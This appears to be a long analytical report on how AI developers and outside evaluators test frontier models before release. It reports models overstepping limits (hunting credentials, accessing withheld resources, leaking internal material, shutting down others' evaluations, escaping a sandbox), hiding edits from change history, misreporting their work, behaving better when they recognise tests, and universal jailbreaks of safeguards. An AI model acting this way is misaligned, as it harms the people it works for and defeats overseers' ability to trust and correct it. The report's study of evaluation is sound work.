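Automation helps even less with tests that involve fine-tuning, which means training a model further on specialised data. Developers can fine-tune a model to find out what a well-equipped attacker might achieve with it. These tests require custom data and outside experts as well as computing power. According to the investigation, OpenAI had committed to running them for risks like biological weapons, but had done so only on older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that no agreed standard required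 fine-tuning and that it followed best practice and documented its methods.

OpenAI did carry out tests of this kind later in 2025 for gpt-oss, its open-weight models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside reviewers examined the company's fine-tuning method over several weeks, and OpenAI changed the method on their advice. The review alone took longer than SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5.

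OpenAI's reply explains why existing tests take less time than they once did, but not how testers could elicit a new model's abilities, fine-tune it or look for unexpected problems within a few days. METR's evaluations of o1 and o3 left those parts incomplete.

### The dispute over checkpoints

The Financial Times also reported that a former technical employee called it bad practice to test a checkpoint and then release a later version. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

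For o3, the complaint was partly right. OpenAI gave its outside assessors both early checkpoints and the versions it was considering for launch, but METR evaluated earlier checkpoints. Whether testing an earlier checkpoint matters depends on what the test measures.

A comparison in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) supports OpenAI's position on capabilities. The company gave GPT-4 multiple-choice exams before and after training it with human feedback, and the average score went from 73.7% to 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed by as much as 13 percentage points in either direction, although chance may explain some of this, since one of these exams had only 30 questions.

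Safety behaviour can change much more. When OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o refused to identify people by their voices, an early version refused in 83% of the cases where it should have, and the released version in 98%. On questions about personal traits that a voice might reveal, the share of correct responses rose from 60% to 84%. A test of the early version would have underestimated the released model's safeguards.

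A late checkpoint is therefore a reasonable substitute for the final model in a test of knowledge, but not in a test of safeguards that engineers are still building. Even the result on knowledge may not apply to o3, because OpenAI trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and a checkpoint from the middle of that training could be considerably weaker than the final model. OpenAI could show how much the two versions of a given model differ by publishing results for both on the same tests.

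OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has let outside evaluators start testing on early checkpoints. The evaluators then need time to repeat the most important tests on the final version, which may not exist until shortly before release.

### Access on the developer's terms

Testing time was still short in July 2026. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers told Axios that they now had far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They were describing the industry, not just OpenAI, and Anthropic's evaluators had also had about a week. Axios did not give dates for individual models, so these accounts cannot be added to the table.

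Testers also said that several groups often share one connection to the model, with a single cap on the number of requests. If three groups equally share the 100 requests a minute from the previous section's example, each needs 100 hours instead of 33, which is more than half of a one-week testing period. Two evaluators with the same seven days of access can therefore complete very different amounts of work, which a table of dates doesn't show.

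Better tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity test, one that would use serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Spending money in advance can save days during the evaluation, but a small organisation may not have it.

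Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said evaluators get short testing periods and limited access because companies are not required to let outsiders test unreleased models. Evaluators therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies, and one who insists on another two weeks may not get access to the next model.

OpenAI's contracts give it further influence. According to excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, outside testers need its written approval before they publish research from their work, and the outputs of unreleased models count as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depends on the result. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but uses access and computing credits from the companies. METR disclosed at the top of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had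 to approve the text.

This arrangement has not prevented all criticism, since METR publicly described its time with o3 as short. But it means that much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's testing periods has passed through OpenAI.

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, questioned the focus on release dates. He argued that a capable, misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's own agents had just attacked the company Hugging Face during a safety evaluation, which supported his point. If he is right, even four weeks of access before a public release can come too late.

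## Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6: one-week tests and an evaluator that gave no verdict

Six months before Hobbhahn made this argument, his organisation, Apollo Research, declined to judge Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had given Apollo early versions of the model in January 2026, less than two weeks before its release. Apollo found nothing alarming, but the model's output often mentioned that it seemed to be in a test, so Apollo thought its good behaviour proved little.

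### About a week per model

External evaluators of Anthropic's models had worked on short schedules for at least a year. The dates below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 and, for the earlier models, from quotations Chen collected. AISI is the British AI Security Institute.

| Model and release | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work took one week |
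| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 29, 2025 | AISI | Access from September 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | AISI | 8 days from November 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least two to three days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | Apollo Research | Checkpoints on January 24 and 26; length not stated |

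Anthropic acknowledged that the testers of Sonnet 4.5 had "fairly short notice". AISI had five working days to test it before the launch. AISI had eight days to test Opus 4.5. That period ended on November 20, four days before the release, if those were calendar days, or on the day of the release if they were working days.

The three days for Opus 4.6 cover only one set of tests, on whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. Anthropic also credits the two government institutes with work on weapons, cyberattacks and safeguards, but doesn't say which institute did what. AISI may therefore have had the model for more than three days, so the testing time may not have been cut further.

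Within a week, CAISI gave Opus 4.6 hundreds of cybersecurity challenges, had it assist specialists with real tasks, and discovered previously unknown vulnerabilities in open and closed software. AISI and Apollo were instead looking for bad behaviour that might be rare or hidden, which a short search can easily miss.

### Evaluation awareness

Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. When an automated tester pressed it to agree with political opinions, it replied "I think you're testing me", according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. After such remarks, it generally behaved unusually well. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo had measured low rates of deception in the model but could not rule out that evaluation awareness was part of the reason.

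Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of alignment when a model recognises that it is being tested. If a well-aligned model and a badly aligned one are equally likely to pass, a pass does not help evaluators tell them apart.

An invented example shows how this adds to the testers' work. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations of a certain kind, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises no tests, 29 runs are enough to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5%. If it recognises 90% of them, it misbehaves in only 1% of runs, and the testers need 299 runs to reach the same threshold. If it recognises all of them, no number of runs will reveal the problem. The testers then have to invent more convincing situations, check whether the model recognises them as tests, and start again if it does.

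Existing tests can also become useless. In October 2025 Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. In all three, the model had shown clear awareness that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust the results to reflect how it would behave in real situations, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025).

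Testers cannot rely on a model's output to show when it has recognised a test. AISI found that Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluation in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5. But when AISI showed it a single interaction and asked whether it was a test, Opus 4.6 identified the test 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Given one real and one simulated conversation, Opus 4.6 picked out the simulated one 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model may recognise a test only when asked, so these figures do not show how many of AISI's results were affected. AISI saw no sabotage and listed evaluation awareness among the limits of that finding.

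Anthropic could examine the model's internal activity. Its researchers recorded that activity on pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other an ordinary conversation, and used the differences to suppress internal signals for "this is a test". When they repeated the behavioural tests, suppressing one of these signals moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly the model's willingness to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions. Blackmail and research sabotage stayed near zero.

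Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness was not hiding important problems. The experiment only partly supports this conclusion, because it did not fully suppress the awareness. In the blackmail test, the researchers still found frequent signs of unspoken awareness. The increase in misuse is also ambiguous, since suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises a malicious request. External evaluators usually can't run this experiment because, as Charnock and colleagues note, they often see only a model's outputs, not its internal activity.

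### Apollo's two checkpoints

Apollo got its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on a Saturday and another on the following Monday. That left at most eight working days before the release, and according to Chen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that.

In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model frequently wrote that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It expected those experiments to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In their joint summary, Apollo and Anthropic wrote that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

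Apollo's experience differs from AISI's, whose tests the model rarely remarked on. The two evaluators used different tests and possibly different checkpoints. The contrast suggests that the model's awareness of being tested depends heavily on how a test is built, and that Apollo might have got a more useful result with new scenarios. But the summary doesn't estimate how long these would have taken, and nobody has shown that another two weeks would have been enough. More time helps only if the evaluator can build a test that the model does not recognise.

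### A staff survey in place of saturated tests

Anthropic had a related problem with its own capability tests, most of which can only show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model that passes may or may not have it. Opus 4.6 passed most of the automated tests for AI research, so those tests could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold.

A model reaches the AI R&D-4 threshold when it could take over the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. In one test, the model had to speed up a piece of machine-learning code. It made the code 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold and 190 times faster with the standard one. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold improvement would take an expert about 40 hours. On another set of research tasks, the model scored 0.612, just above the 0.6 cutoff. Anthropic would have been confident that the model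 had not reached the threshold if it had scored below that cutoff.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey. It asked 16 technical employees whether the model could, more likely than not, replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Several of the five who gave positive answers had also given answers that seemed inconsistent with them, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each either had been thinking of a different or easier standard or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job.

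Clearing up the contradictions was reasonable, but Anthropic describes no similar conversation with the eleven who had said no, so the follow-up could only reduce the number of positive answers. Such changes matter a lot in a survey of 16 people. If they were a random sample, five positive answers would be compatible with 14% to 56% of technical staff holding that view, and no positive answers with at most 19%. Anthropic had set no pass mark in advance, and the respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

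The survey is also hard to compare with the previous one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that none of the 18 people surveyed about Opus 4.5, who included some of its heaviest users, thought it could replace a researcher. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic deliberately included people from a wider range of jobs. Heavy users know a model's abilities best, but their work may be unusually easy to automate.

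Still, employees said that the model struggled to manage week-long tasks on its own, revise its plans and weigh the organisation's priorities. A review of how staff used it found many real tasks that it failed and that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Since the threshold requires full automation, such failures are good evidence that the model had not reached it. They do not show how far below the threshold it was. Anthropic called the margin unclear and expected models in the near future to cross the threshold.

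In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model but that the process was breaking down. He argued in the first part of the review that if a model passes every test for an ability, the developer should either presume that the model has the ability or admit that it needed better tests. Anthropic admitted that it needed better tests, but it had none ready when it had to decide.

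Lack of time affected the remaining evidence too. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the evaluation software and analyse results "under time pressure". It acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own assessment, but considered the risk small for this model. In a trial in which experts wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus, those using Opus 4.6 made 6.6 critical errors on average, compared with 5.6 for those using Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group had four, so the extra errors may have come from the shorter time or from a less helpful model. The missing day probably did not change the conclusion, because 6.6 errors is far above 1.8, the level at which Anthropic would no longer have ruled out the danger.

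### What a missing verdict should mean for a release

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 ten days after Apollo received its second checkpoint. One argument for this timing is that Apollo had found no evidence of danger and Anthropic had other evidence. Staff had used the model for real work, in settings that looked less like tests, and an automated monitor had checked about 10% of its actions in Anthropic's coding tool. The model sometimes behaved recklessly, for example by using another person's access token, but Anthropic saw no systematic deception. If every evaluator without a result could delay a release, an overworked evaluator would have a veto, and developers would have a reason to invite fewer evaluators.

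The danger is that people gradually come to treat a missing verdict as a favourable one. Five days after the release, Anthropic published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work. According to METR's review (2026), Anthropic argued in it that several kinds of evidence, including external testing, had revealed no dangerous misaligned goals. This holds even if one includes Apollo's tests, but Apollo had explicitly said that they should not count.

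*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the missing verdict should have been treated as an alarm. The best argument for waiting is that Apollo's difficulty came from the model itself. Good behaviour in tests is least informative when a model recognises them, and later models will probably do so more often. A delay costs the developer some revenue, but nobody can undo harm that the model has already caused. And if releases go ahead without a verdict, developers have little reason to give evaluators more time. But a delay needs an end, because without a planned experiment and an estimate of its length, Anthropic could have waited a month and still had no verdict.

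The third possibility is to release the model and disclose the gap, as Anthropic did. Evaluators can then openly abstain instead of drawing a conclusion from too little evidence, and readers know to give the tests less weight. AISI, which had three days, instead published a narrow result and listed the reasons to doubt it. Either approach is more useful than just stating that outside experts tested the model. But disclosure at launch comes too late for anyone outside the company to influence the decision.

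If an external evaluator gives no verdict and nothing else supports the developer's claim, the developer should delay or restrict the release. If the verdict was meant as an additional check, disclosing that it is missing can be enough. Opus 4.6 was closer to the second case, because Anthropic had evidence from real use and from the model's internals. But Anthropic had produced almost all of that evidence itself, so the release mainly lacked an independent judgement of the model's alignment.

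## A biology trial slower than the models, and decisions taken as a precaution

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested in a laboratory whether language models help beginners with the physical work of making a virus, which written tests cannot show. It reported that people with access to the models completed the work about as rarely as people without. The results were published on February 18, 2026, 13 days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, but the trial involved Claude Opus 4, a model three versions older. Anthropic and OpenAI had needed to decide how to treat the tested models months earlier, and both had applied stronger safeguards without knowing whether they were necessary.

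### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. From June 26 to August 22, 2025, they worked in a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but the researchers blocked their access to language models.

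The tasks followed the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Staff told participants the goal of each task but not the method, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

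In the language-model group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to language models makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect of access may therefore lie anywhere between making success about a quarter less likely and making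 it more than twice as likely.

Participants with language models also tended to get further before they got stuck, and were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. But the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

### What the trial could detect

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group would complete the core tasks. About 150 people would have been enough to detect a difference that large. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, so the trial could easily miss a smaller but still worrying effect.

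If language models doubled the odds of success, from 5 successes for every 71 failures to 10 for every 71, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If the models tripled the odds, the success rate would rise to about 17%, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting. By a standard approximation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting doubled odds would need more than 300 people in each group. That is about four times as many participants and laboratory places, but the trial would not have to last longer, because everyone could work at the same time.

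The results make a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase on a typical task, unlikely for these models and these users. They are less informative about a real attack. Hong and colleagues made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying the DNA task and testing the steps separately. But a real attacker could study at home, which the participants were not allowed to do, and could keep trying for longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

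### Three or four model generations late

| Date | Trial | Models |
|---|---|---|
| June 26, 2025 | Laboratory work begins | Participants can use Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others |
| July 17 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT agent |
| August 7 | Participants get GPT-5 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| August 18 | Participants get Claude Opus 4.1 | |
| August 22 | Laboratory work ends | |
| September 29 | | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
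| November 19 | | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| November 24 | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 |
| By January 2026 | | OpenAI has GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex |
| February 5 | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex |
| February 18 | Hong and colleagues publish the results | |

Between the first day of the trial and its publication, Anthropic went from Opus 4 to 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI went from o3 to GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3. If each new version number counts as a generation, the published results were three generations behind for Anthropic and four for OpenAI. Participants had access to GPT-5 only in the last two weeks of the trial and to Opus 4.1 only in the last week.

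The laboratory work took eight of the 34 weeks from start to publication. The other 26 went to analysis, writing and an advisory board's review of whether publication was safe, so faster reporting would have saved more time than a shorter trial. Results published on the day the laboratory work ended would still have been one model generation late. Developers may have learned the results before the public did, because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped pay for the trial, had a representative on the advisory board.

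### What an old trial shows about a new model

The trial does not set an upper limit on how much a newer model can help. It also does not establish a minimum benefit. A newer model presumably helps at least as much as an older one, but the trial's interval starts at 0.74, which is compatible with the older model giving no help.

Other findings stay useful for longer. The internet group's success rates don't depend on any language model, so the next researchers can plan for a rate of 6.6% instead of 18.8%. The trial also gives reason not to read too much into written tests. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is older than any of its models in the trial, already outscored human experts on a difficult virology test. Beginners who used newer models in the trial still mostly failed in the laboratory.

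Hong and colleagues also identified specific weaknesses that testers can check for in a new model within days. If the model reliably picks the right DNA fragments and reagents for the same task, it has removed one of the obstacles that held the participants back, and the 1.4 estimate is probably too low for it. If it still makes the old mistakes, the old result is more likely to apply. This check cannot replace a new trial, but it can show whether one is urgent.

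### Claude Opus 4: below the limit but too close to it

A developer that cannot wait for a trial can use precautionary classification, which means treating a model as having crossed a capability threshold because the tests so far cannot rule this out. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter set of safeguards. The threshold for ASL-3 is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

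Anthropic had run a much quicker trial, in which people planned on paper how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten had up to two days, and experts from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group with only internet access scored 25% on average, and the group that also had Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Every plan contained at least one critical failure. This was the only trial with human participants that the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed across seven leading developers.

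Anthropic had decided that an increase of up to 2.8 times was acceptable. Opus 4 was below this limit, but Anthropic thought the result was too close to it to rule out the danger. This was reasonable with such small groups. Both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points, so at the extremes the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Anthropic did clear the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which raised scores by a factor of only 1.7.

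The upper limit was less sensible. A fivefold increase was supposed to indicate significant additional risk, but *Claude 4 You safety and alignment* pointed out that five times the control group's 25% is 125%. The trial could therefore clear a model or leave the question open, but it could not show that a model had reached the level Anthropic considered clearly dangerous.

Other evidence pointed towards danger. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.8 that counted as evidence for ASL-3, and Deloitte's experts saw substantially more risk in parts of the path to a weapon. But as models approach a threshold, "it takes longer to determine their status", according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not certain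 the model posed a severe biological risk, but had not ruled it out.

Anthropic turned on classifiers that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of help, at first only help with biological weapons. It added slower but more thorough monitoring, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and exemptions for vetted users. It also limited how fast data can leave its systems, which makes a large model hard to steal unnoticed.

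According to Anthropic's announcement, its policy at the time required the stricter safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. The company therefore had to apply them when the evidence was unclear. Anthropic said it would keep testing and might remove the safeguards if Opus 4 turned out not to need them.

### ChatGPT agent: many small steps

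Three weeks into the laboratory trial, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI classified it as "High" in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, according to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

On most tests, the agent was only slightly better than o3 or no better. It had an advantage where it could search many sources. It correctly answered four of ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts who spent three to five hours each with the agent thought it could significantly help people with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could delay a semi-experienced attacker by months.

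OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that several small improvements can together cross it even if none of them looks important. A company that compares each model only with the last can miss this. If it considers a 5% improvement too small to matter, ten such improvements would raise no concern, yet the final model would be 63% better than the original.

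OpenAI trained the agent to refuse detailed help with risky biology and ran two automated monitors on all its traffic. One picked out conversations about biology, and the other checked whether an answer was dangerous. Staff could ban users who seemed to be working on a weapon. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a LessWrong post, noted that OpenAI's case for safety depended for the first time on these safeguards instead of on the model's lack of ability.

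### GPT-5.3-Codex: every test passed

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity. A model reaches High in this area if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests that OpenAI used as warning signs, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios in simulated networks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

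OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for the High level. The simulated networks had no defenders to notice and interrupt an attack, and the model solved none of a separate set of multi-stage scenarios by the security company Irregular. OpenAI therefore could not be sure that the model had reached High, but could no longer rule it out. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, left out this uncertainty when he called the model OpenAI's first that "hits 'high'", in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

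The safeguards again included refusal training and automated monitors, which could send some risky requests to a less capable model. OpenAI also required people who often used the riskier functions to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

### The argument for precaution

The argument behind these three decisions has three premises:

- the test that would settle the question cannot finish before the release;
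- wrongly clearing a dangerous model costs more than wrongly restricting a harmless one;
- safeguards are ready that would prevent much of the harm.

If all three are true, the developer should restrict the model now and keep testing. A simple calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Let *p* be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, *H* the expected harm from releasing such a model without the safeguards, *e* the share of this harm that the safeguards prevent, and *C* their total cost. The safeguards are worth using if

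**p × e × H > C**

Suppose the expected harm from a crossing is $1 billion, and safeguards that cost $10 million would prevent half of it. The safeguards are worth using if the chance of a crossing is above 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer can justify safeguards without thinking a crossing is likely. By the same reasoning, safeguards that don't work are never worth their cost, however dangerous the model may be.

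### Whether the test really cannot finish in time

An eight-week laboratory trial cannot fit into a testing window of one to three weeks. But the developer chooses the release date, so Anthropic could have delayed Opus 4 until it had a clearer answer. The delay would have gained little if the safeguards work, but the argument for precaution supports waiting if they do not.

OpenAI had completed its tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, and the model had passed them, but a harder test with active defenders was missing. Time was therefore not the obvious obstacle. Waiting another month would have helped only if someone had used it to develop that test.

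Applying safeguards as a precaution can also remove the pressure to find out whether a model needs them. Three weeks after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI described GPT-5 in almost the same words, again without definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold in biology. In February 2026, it was still treating its newest models as High. Once the safeguards are in place, a definite answer changes little for the current model, but developers still need one to decide whether they can remove the safeguards and to judge how close the model is to the next threshold.

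### What wrong restrictions cost

In biology, underestimating a model's dangerous capabilities could contribute to thousands of deaths, whereas overestimating them blocks some legitimate research. For this reason, the biosecurity organisation NTI endorsed OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent and recommended it to other developers in *Risky Business*.

The precautions still burden researchers. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to withhold detailed practical help with work that could also help develop vaccines, and the company had not finished its access programme for trusted biologists at launch. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, about 35% of what the second monitor flagged was harmless. This figure doesn't show how often ordinary users were wrongly refused, because their requests are usually easier to classify.

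In cybersecurity, the harms of blocking users and of helping them are more evenly balanced. Defenders look for the same flaws as attackers, as OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges, so blocking a defender can leave a flaw for an attacker to exploit. The monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex was also less accurate. On difficult examples, about three quarters of the model responses it flagged did not belong in the restricted categories. OpenAI's choice to leave most functions available by default and check the identity of frequent users is a sensible compromise, although an attacker may get some help before being detected.

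### Whether the safeguards are ready

Anthropic and OpenAI could act quickly because they had prepared. After Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had decided to protect its next top model whether or not the tests required it, and had invited outsiders to attack the new classifiers. OpenAI had worked on its biological safeguards for more than a year.

A safeguard that is ready to switch on may still be easy to defeat. Before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that get around a safeguard on many different requests. They found six that worked on every test request. The British AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, it obtained forbidden output on 78% of a set of harmful requests. OpenAI decided the problems did not need to block the release and promised to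 fix them afterwards. It argued that anyone who got past the monitor would still face other controls, such as account suspension. This may be true, but the precaution was weaker than the classification suggests.

Under the same argument, a developer with no safeguard ready must delay the model or release it much more narrowly. It then loses some or all use of the model, rather than just wrongly refusing a few requests. A developer may therefore be most willing to classify a model as dangerous when it has little to lose by doing so. These three decisions don't show whether a developer would do the same with more to lose, because in each case the developer had safeguards that allowed it to release the model.

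### Whether the next threshold holds

Once a developer has applied the safeguards for one level, it has to rule out the next level, where the safeguards are more expensive and may not exist. Critics worry that the developer will then demand stronger evidence of danger or reinterpret its rules. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made such an accusation on the day the news about Opus 4 came out. In August 2026, however, OpenAI also said that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which is evidence against a general pattern.

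But the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex supports the worry. OpenAI's framework seemed to require safeguards for the internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity. In the system card, OpenAI called this wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require them only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that it had no robust test of that ability. It monitored internal use after the fact, so it could not stop harm as it happened, and it said this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal safety case.

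OpenAI disclosed all of this, and its monitoring suggested that the model rarely misbehaved. The narrower rule also makes sense, because a model that cannot work independently for long is less able to sabotage research or escape. But OpenAI had safeguards for the model's hacking ability when it applied the "cannot rule out" standard there. It did not apply that standard to the model's independence, for which its safeguards were not ready.

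## Claude Mythos Preview: 24 hours of testing before internal use

Less than three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic had to decide whether its staff could safely use a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be far more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic held a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage internal systems before opening it to widespread use inside the company. Anthropic had never held such a review before.

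Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available to staff on February 24, 2026. Six weeks later, on April 7, it published the system card and gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and Anthropic wanted defenders to benefit first. Its safety policy did not require this restriction. Anthropic later released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public.

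### What the testers did in 24 hours

With earlier models, Anthropic had allowed internal use as soon as tests during training suggested that a checkpoint was ready. Staff could then run it in coding tools such as Claude Code, where a model can take many actions in a row with little supervision. This time, Anthropic kept the first usable version out of these tools for 24 hours and gave access only to a small test group. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal activity) ran about a dozen quick sets of tests in parallel. They included:

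- an automated audit, in which another AI model tried to provoke bad behaviour in simulated situations, and a variant with the internal signals for "this is a test" suppressed;
- tests of abilities that would help the model evade safeguards;
- checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous capabilities;
- measurements of how much the model could work out without writing down any reasoning;
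- a replay of a week of real prompts from Anthropic's coding agents, with a monitor checking the responses;
- a review of the model's recent behaviour in reinforcement learning;
- attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, or the company's root cryptographic keys.

The team combined the results into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before they lifted the block. Anthropic mentions no outside evaluator in this process.

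The testers found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing harmful goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys even under pressure. In one case it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it.

Some results were less reassuring. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without alerting a monitor. It could also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to rule out hidden plans. It sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, or submitted mathematical proofs that it had identified as wrong.

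### What the review missed

The most worrying behaviour appeared only after staff started using the model. Early versions searched the memory of running programs for passwords and other credentials, and in several cases gained access to resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. One version published internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes. When asked to stop one evaluation, another version shut down all similar evaluations that other staff were running, despite specific warnings to be careful.

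In rare cases, the model also tried to hide what it had done. After finding a way to edit files it had no permission to change, it made sure the edits would not appear in the change history. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. It acknowledged that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first deployed them internally.

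Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was recklessly trying to finish its tasks and had no hidden goal. If so, the review's main finding was correct but did not rule out harm, because a model without hostile plans can still leak confidential material or destroy colleagues' work.

The review had trouble reproducing the conditions in which this happened. Anthropic had worried most about long tasks, but its automated auditor could not convincingly simulate very long sessions. The small test group also gave the model less varied work than the whole company later did, and the 24-hour limit encouraged testers to concentrate on the most blatant failures. Anthropic concluded that it should have tried out the tests on an even earlier checkpoint to fix technical problems before the 24 hours began.

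OpenAI had a similar difficulty with an unreleased model that summer. The model took an hour to find a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then used the flaw to upload code to a public site. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. A half-hour test would have made the new model look as safe as the old ones.

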